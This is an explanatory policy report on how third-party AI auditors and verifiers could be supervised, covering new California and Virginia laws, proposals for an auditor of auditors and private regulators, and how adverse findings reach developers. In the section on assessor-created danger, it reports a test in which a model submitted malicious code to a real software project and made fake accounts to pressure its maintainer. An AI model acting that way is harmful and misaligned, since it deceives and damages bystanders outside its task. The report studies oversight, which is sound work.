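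Supervisors can learn more from re-checks, in which an inspector repeats part of a finished audit or reads the file to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The results also give the supervisor grounds for discipline, such as a fine, a suspension or a ban. Liability lets clients or injured people sue an assessor for negligence. It works best for ordinary losses, since no assessor could pay for a catastrophe. Very large liabilities might also drive out careful assessors, who can lose a lawsuit through bad luck.

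### What California and Virginia have enacted

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and Virginia's governor had signed HB 797 by April.

| Law | What it creates | When | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | A public registry of AI auditors and a ban on unregistered ones | From January 2029 | How to judge an auditor's competence, and whether anyone will inspect finished audits |
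| SB 813 | Criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" | By January 2028 | Which methods are good enough, and when the first designations will happen |
| HB 797 | A feasibility study | Report due by November 2026 | Whether Virginia should have such verifiers, and which agency would license them |

#### AB 1405

Under California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state from 2029 without registering with its Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may well fall outside this definition.

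An applicant has to describe its services, certifications and standards, but the Act doesn't require the agency to check whether the applicant is competent. The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors can't assess their own work, so a firm that designed a company's controls couldn't later audit them. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the audited company. METR's evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic would have broken this rule if it had been in force and the assessment had counted as a covered audit. An auditor also can't assign anyone to an audit who was employed by the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in that job during that time.

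An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. Legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can start discussing a job with the company the day after finishing the audit.

The Act relies on complaints to find bad audits. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. But the Act requires auditors to give their report only to the company they audited, which has no reason to complain about leniency. The auditor's own staff are the most likely to complain, and the Act protects them from retaliation. It also makes auditors keep their evidence for ten years, which would at least make later re-checks possible.

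Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead of the Act's, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Large accounting firms may do much of the auditing, so an accounting regulator could end up judging many AI audits.

Even light supervision costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is between half and all of CAISI's annual budget.

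#### SB 813

SB 813 requires the same agency to write, by January 2028, the criteria for which auditors count as experts. It sets no date for naming the first auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider auditors' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors. A company can pay its auditor at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

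The Act leaves the hardest question, how to measure risk, largely to the applicants, who propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must convene working groups on standards that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers might catch one another's self-serving suggestions, but they also share an interest in easy standards.

Each verifier must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding or governance. The report doesn't have to include the verifier's findings, so state officials could learn little from it about how dangerous the models are.

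Nobody has to hire one of these verifiers. Under California's two laws, registration is compulsory but involves no test of competence, and the designation that does test competence is optional, so the laws don't create the licensing process that the Transparency Coalition describes.

#### HB 797

According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), Virginia's bill began as a licensing scheme under the Virginia Information Technologies Agency. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that it would add complexity "without clear evidence" of better consumer protection or public safety. The objection has some merit, since nobody has measured whether AI verifiers prevent harm, but there can be no such evidence until somebody tries them.

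The final Act (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) only requires a legislative commission to study a framework for independent verification organizations, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a scheme would cost. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The study's budget is $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

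The votes of 84–14 and 40–0 are stronger evidence of support for an inexpensive study than of the growing consensus that Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, presented them as showing. The information technology agency may also be a poor choice of supervisor. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that the watchdog criticised the agency in October for having unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk.

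### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger supervisor, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, which would make them legitimate, while the body could hire and adapt as quickly as a private organisation. The body could punish bad work by revoking an auditor's accreditation.

Parts of this could start without a new law. Brundage and colleagues want the field to set up a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified to audit governance wouldn't automatically be qualified to test for biological risks. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published checks on the quality of past audits.

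The most obvious danger is capture, because in a field of a few hundred people, inspectors would often have worked with the assessors they inspect and might hope to do so again. The body could recruit some inspectors from other fields, such as nuclear safety or statistics, and publish its findings so that others could criticise them. Neither step would protect it from political interference. The PCAOB reported far fewer serious deficiencies after the SEC replaced most of its board, and outsiders still can't tell whether audits improved.

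Each layer of supervision needs its own supervisor, but this is less of a problem than it seems because each layer has an easier job than the one below. An assessor has to estimate a risk. An inspector only has to decide whether the assessor's file supports the estimate, and a legislator can look at how often inspectors and assessors disagree. But if everyone in the field misunderstands a risk, adding layers won't reveal the mistake.

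The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would both fund and accredit assessors, so it would have a reason to overlook bad work it had paid for.

### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a different model in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Every company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed rules and compete for clients. The government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

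This approach is attractive because officials wouldn't need to invent the best tests themselves. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour would win business, and the rules would improve without a new law. The first version of SB 813 took a similar approach. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications for renewable three-year terms.

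Competition could also make regulators more lenient, since a developer would usually prefer the one that requires the least of it. Supporters can reply that a regulator loses its licence if its clients miss the public target, so regulators compete only on how to meet it. This reply is strong for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare regulators, but weak for catastrophes, because strict and careless regulators would probably both have clean records for years.

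The government could instead measure how well private regulators detect faults by planting some in test systems, such as a missing filter on one channel, and counting how many each regulator finds. Suppose a good regulator finds 80 per cent of planted faults and a weak one finds 40 per cent. If passing requires finding at least seven of ten planted faults, about 88 per cent of good regulators would pass and about 5 per cent of weak ones. Officials would therefore learn more from ten planted faults than from decades without a catastrophe. But they can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and regulators might specialise in finding those.

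Capture would be harder to prevent in this market than in most, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one as a client might bankrupt a regulator. The government could assign regulators to developers at random, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve the regulators.

### When a certificate protects the developer

The first version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for certifying their models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Such a reward is meant to bring companies into a voluntary scheme, but a developer could hire a weak verifier and receive the same protection.

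Suppose that an accident would cost a developer $1 billion in damages. A strict verifier demands fixes worth $5 million, which reduce the chance of the accident from 2 to 1 per cent. A lenient verifier demands nothing. If certification blocks 80 per cent of successful claims, the developer's expected costs are as follows (all the figures are invented):

| Legal rule | With the lenient verifier | With the strict verifier |
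|---|---|---|
| No protection | $20 million | $15 million |
| Protection with any certificate | $4 million | $7 million |
| Protection only with the strict verifier's certificate | $20 million | $7 million |

Without protection, the developer saves money by choosing the strict verifier and making the fixes. If any certificate brings protection, the lenient verifier becomes cheaper, and choosing it doubles the chance of an accident. Protection works well only if someone can tell a strict verifier from a lenient one, so a legislature should probably set up re-checks before it offers protection.

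California's final law avoids the problem. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm, so a court can ask how good the audit was. But this gives developers less reason to use designated verifiers.

### Three ways a scheme can fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A useful way to judge the schemes is to check whether they avoid these failures.

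California's final laws do fairly well on the last point, since SB 813 no longer presumes that a certified developer was careful, but they do worse on the others. AB 1405 covers only audits of compliance with state law, so its auditors have no duty to look for dangers the law doesn't mention. SB 813 lets verifiers propose what to measure.

An auditor of auditors could do better, because Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's practices as a whole and include harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. Whether this happens would depend on the standards the government approves.

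Regulatory markets depend even more on the goals officials set. If those goals are chosen because they are easy to measure, private regulators will work hard on frequent, visible harms and have little reason to study rare or gradual ones. A limit on perplexity has the opposite problem. It might restrain a model with unknown dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't help someone harmed by a model well below the limit.

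### When the assessor creates the danger

Supervisors also have to protect people from harm caused by the tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute said no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

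The model's behaviour is evidence about Anthropic's training, but the institute chose the conditions that let it affect a bystander. Testers have good reasons to switch off safeguards and to make a test realistic, but doing both with a live internet connection puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

A supervisor could require assessors to contain dangerous tests, monitor them, and report incidents as developers must. SB 813 makes a start by requiring the agency to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it decides how to suspend verifiers. Its definition of an auditor lists people, partnerships, academic institutions, non-profits and corporations, but not government bodies, so it probably wouldn't cover an institute like Britain's.

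Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith testing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody has to compensate a victim. Under such a rule, the maintainer of a damaged project could presumably still sue an evaluator who had left a dangerous model connected to the internet without adequate precautions.

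## What happens after an adverse finding

Better supervision would make assessors' findings more reliable, but someone with authority over the model still has to act on them. An adverse finding usually has to get through seven steps before a decision changes and someone checks that the change worked. The developer can stop it during most of these steps.

### From a draft to a changed decision

First, the developer reads the draft and points out factual mistakes. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Either could have held up the summary, Anthropic by insisting on a change or METR by refusing to sign off. Much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so METR would have struggled to check some corrections. Readers can't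 tell whether a developer's edits corrected mistakes or softened conclusions unless the assessor publishes those edits.

The report then goes to the executives who decide on training and release. They can accept a finding, dispute it or not reply, and an assessor working under a voluntary agreement can't make them do anything else.

The board can overrule the executives, but managers often control what it sees, so an assessor needs the right to send her report directly to the board. Even then, some executives may sit on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the chief executive is a member of Anthropic's board and the president chairs it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, which gives people with no financial stake some influence. But the founders' holding company gets 50.1 per cent of the vote on most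 other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A regulator receives the finding only if a law or contract provides for it. Under Illinois's law, the developer sends the state a redacted copy, so its redactions could hide a finding from officials as well as the public. Officials who do receive a finding can also classify it or decline to act on it.

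The developer can stop publication if it has a veto, as Anthropic had over METR's October review. If it has only a redaction right, as Anthropic had over the November assessment, it can still weaken the report.

An assessor should be able to report separately to the board, the regulator and the public. Suppose each route has a 70 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. If a finding has to pass through all three in turn, it gets through only $0.7^3$, or about 34 per cent, of the time. If the assessor can use all three at once, at least one works $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97 per cent, of the time.

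The sixth step is a remedy. Only the developer can retrain the model, repair a filter or postpone a launch, and it may choose a less demanding remedy than the finding warrants. METR judged the argument about automated research in the February 2026 risk report inadequate and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. That revision would help readers but would not change the model or its safeguards. Government testing has had more concrete results, since developers fixed some of the problems testers found before release.

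Finally, someone has to test the remedy, and the developer can prevent this by denying the assessor further access. The assessor also needs new test cases. If she broke a filter with 20 prompts and the developer then trained it to block those 20, repeating them would show very little. If she tries 60 new prompts and none gets through, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such prompts would work, since $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$.

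### Four powers

An assessor or overseer can have up to four powers over a developer. The power to inform lets it tell others what it found. The power to require an answer obliges the developer to respond, for example by explaining in writing why it rejects a recommendation. The power to require a remedy obliges the developer to fix the problem. The power to block lets the overseer stop the developer from releasing a model or letting staff use it inside the company.

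| Who | Strongest power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Inform | Anthropic can redact some of what they publish |
| British and American government testers | Inform | Developers take part voluntarily |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Inform | They report to board committees, and nobody has promised to publish |
| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | Inform, with a right to relevant materials | Audits start in 2028 |
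| The European Commission | Block release in the EU | It has less hold over models used only internally |
| A developer's own board | Block release or internal use | It is part of the company |

Most outsiders can only report what they find. In its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic describes the job of its embedded evaluators as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring key metrics. An Illinois auditor must make recommendations, but the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

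The European Commission is the main exception. Under the AI Act it can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers mainly cover models on the European market. A model that speeds up AI research inside an American company could be dangerous without reaching that market.

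The United States Congress could also require answers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it for competitors to read. But subpoenas are slow and political, so they are badly suited to a launch that is a week away.

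### Should outsiders have a veto?

The main argument for a veto is accountability. If a model causes a catastrophe, most of the harm will fall on people who had no say in its release. At present, an adverse finding affects the release only if the developer chooses to act on it. A public body with a veto could represent the public, and voters could hold the politicians who oversee it responsible for how it used that power.

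A veto could also make it easier for any one company to be cautious, because a developer that stops voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that stops every developer at the same point leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Dario Amodei has urged federal pauses in AI training, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). But a national veto wouldn't bind foreign developers, so it could help a less careful competitor abroad.

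The cost of delay depends on how often the assessor is wrong. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that an assessor blocks 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. These figures are invented. The assessor would rightly block 16 models and wrongly block 98. If $H$ is the harm from releasing a dangerous model and $D$ is the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, the veto is worthwhile when

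$$16H > 98D, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{D} > 6.1$$

A catastrophe would easily pass this test, but an ordinary fault might not, which is a good reason to limit a veto to the most severe risks.

Assessors might also become too cautious, because people would blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for a useful model they held back. If they wrongly blocked 40 per cent of safe models instead of 10, $H$ would have to be about 25 times $D$. That would be a serious drawback, but a catastrophe would still be far more than 25 times as bad as a few weeks' delay.

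Capture seems a stronger objection to a veto. A veto would give developers much more reason to influence the assessor, and a captured assessor would approve dangerous models, making them look safe. If it blocked only 10 per cent of the 20 dangerous models in the example, the other 18 would go on sale with its approval. Developers might also share less with an assessor that had a veto. They can be fairly open with METR today partly because METR can't stop a launch.

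A more basic difficulty is that the science is immature, as Cotra stresses. A veto would therefore depend heavily on private judgment, and a developer would have little basis for an appeal.

Splitting the power to pause a model between the assessor and a public authority would meet some of these objections. The assessor could trigger a short pause, the developer would have to answer in writing, and the authority would then decide whether to extend it. The pause would lapse if the authority did nothing, so an assessor could not stop a model indefinitely. Officials would still need enough expertise to judge the dispute. The pause would also have to cover training and internal use, because a model can be dangerous inside the company even if its release is blocked.

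### Indirect levers

People who can't block a model can still impose consequences on a developer that ignores a finding. Investors are the clearest example so far. Using board committees, insurance and government purchasing this way is mostly still planned.

The White House accord relies on board committees. Stan reports that by 31 January 2027 each company should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. This commitment is weaker than the promise to hire an auditor, which has a firm date. A committee can be useful if it meets the auditor without managers present, requires a written answer to each finding and later checks that the company carried out the remedy. Enron's finance committee had the authority to review the LJM deals but barely used it. Anthropic will be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from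 some requirements for independent directors.

Penalties matter only when a finding shows that the developer broke a rule. Until 2028, Illinois can't fine a developer for skipping an audit, and an honest but badly mistaken risk assessment may not break any rule.

An insurer can respond to a bad finding by raising the premium, excluding a risk from the policy or demanding a repair before renewal. If a finding added $10 million a year to a developer's premium, the developer would have a clear financial reason to make a $3 million repair. Insurers can do this only if their policies cover AI risks, and some have asked to exclude those risks.

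Governments can also act as customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the frontier developers they buy from, with stricter requirements for health and defence, and to insist on explicit insurance for AI risks. A purchasing rule could take effect faster than a new safety law. It would also cover internal practices if the contract applied to the whole company. But a department that badly wants a model may waive the requirement, and a developer with plenty of private customers could do without the contract. None of the main American laws and pledges of 2026 seems to include such a rule.

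Investors can sell their shares or pay less for them, though at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose when, on 30 November 2026, it announced a delay to its next model. The rise is evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution, though one case doesn't prove that they reward safety. Investors also have a legal right to accurate information. American securities law can make a company liable for materially misleading statements in the filing for a share sale, which gives it a strong reason to disclose bad news there.

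Whistleblowers can take a finding to the board, a regulator or the press if executives ignore it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a report has changed a decision, because such reports are usually confidential.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 5 November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. These appear to be the same threshold, which is in the automated research section of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

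*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the condition. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Mythos 5.2, isn't close to doing this. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years of improvement at the baseline rate. Other causes, such as extra staff, can contribute to the doubling, but automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

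METR and Anthropic used different evidence and considered different dates. METR used acceleration in Anthropic's data to assess whether the July models had already crossed the threshold. It called this plausible but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's determination concerned "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. It was therefore consistent with the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic had written the day before that it didn't think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

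It makes sense to count expectations because a benchmark score shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but couldn't publish them.

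#### What the policy required

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports on its progress that are open to external review. Another goal was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met a version of this goal for chemical and biological safeguards on 6 October, based on its own comparison.

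None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". So Anthropic had to do more monitoring, research and reporting, but could keep building more capable models.

It is also unclear whether meeting the threshold guaranteed an outside review. Anthropic promises a review if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but it could argue that no existing model has crossed it, because the threshold was met by expectation.

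Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight. Anthropic was considering changes to the policy to preserve human control. A month later, it still listed the July version as the latest.

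#### Whether METR's finding changed anything

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its first filing that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that it has missed one before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |
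| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to the next model |

The determination came after METR published its review, but Anthropic had publicly said it was close three days before publication, so the order of events does not show that METR prompted the determination. METR may still have influenced that earlier statement, since its investigation had been under way for months and Anthropic must have seen the review beforehand to decide on redactions. The two organisations may instead have reached similar views because they were studying the same data. Anthropic's duty to keep its filing accurate could also have prompted the determination. These explanations could all be partly true.

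The link to the November delay is even weaker. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei said he wanted to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety" and was not responding to any specific incident. Johnson adds that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

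Anthropic was also under growing criticism from AI safety researchers at the time, as Nolan notes, and it was selling shares to the public. A dated record of what its leaders believed and planned before they saw METR's draft would be much better evidence of METR's influence than the order of the announcements.
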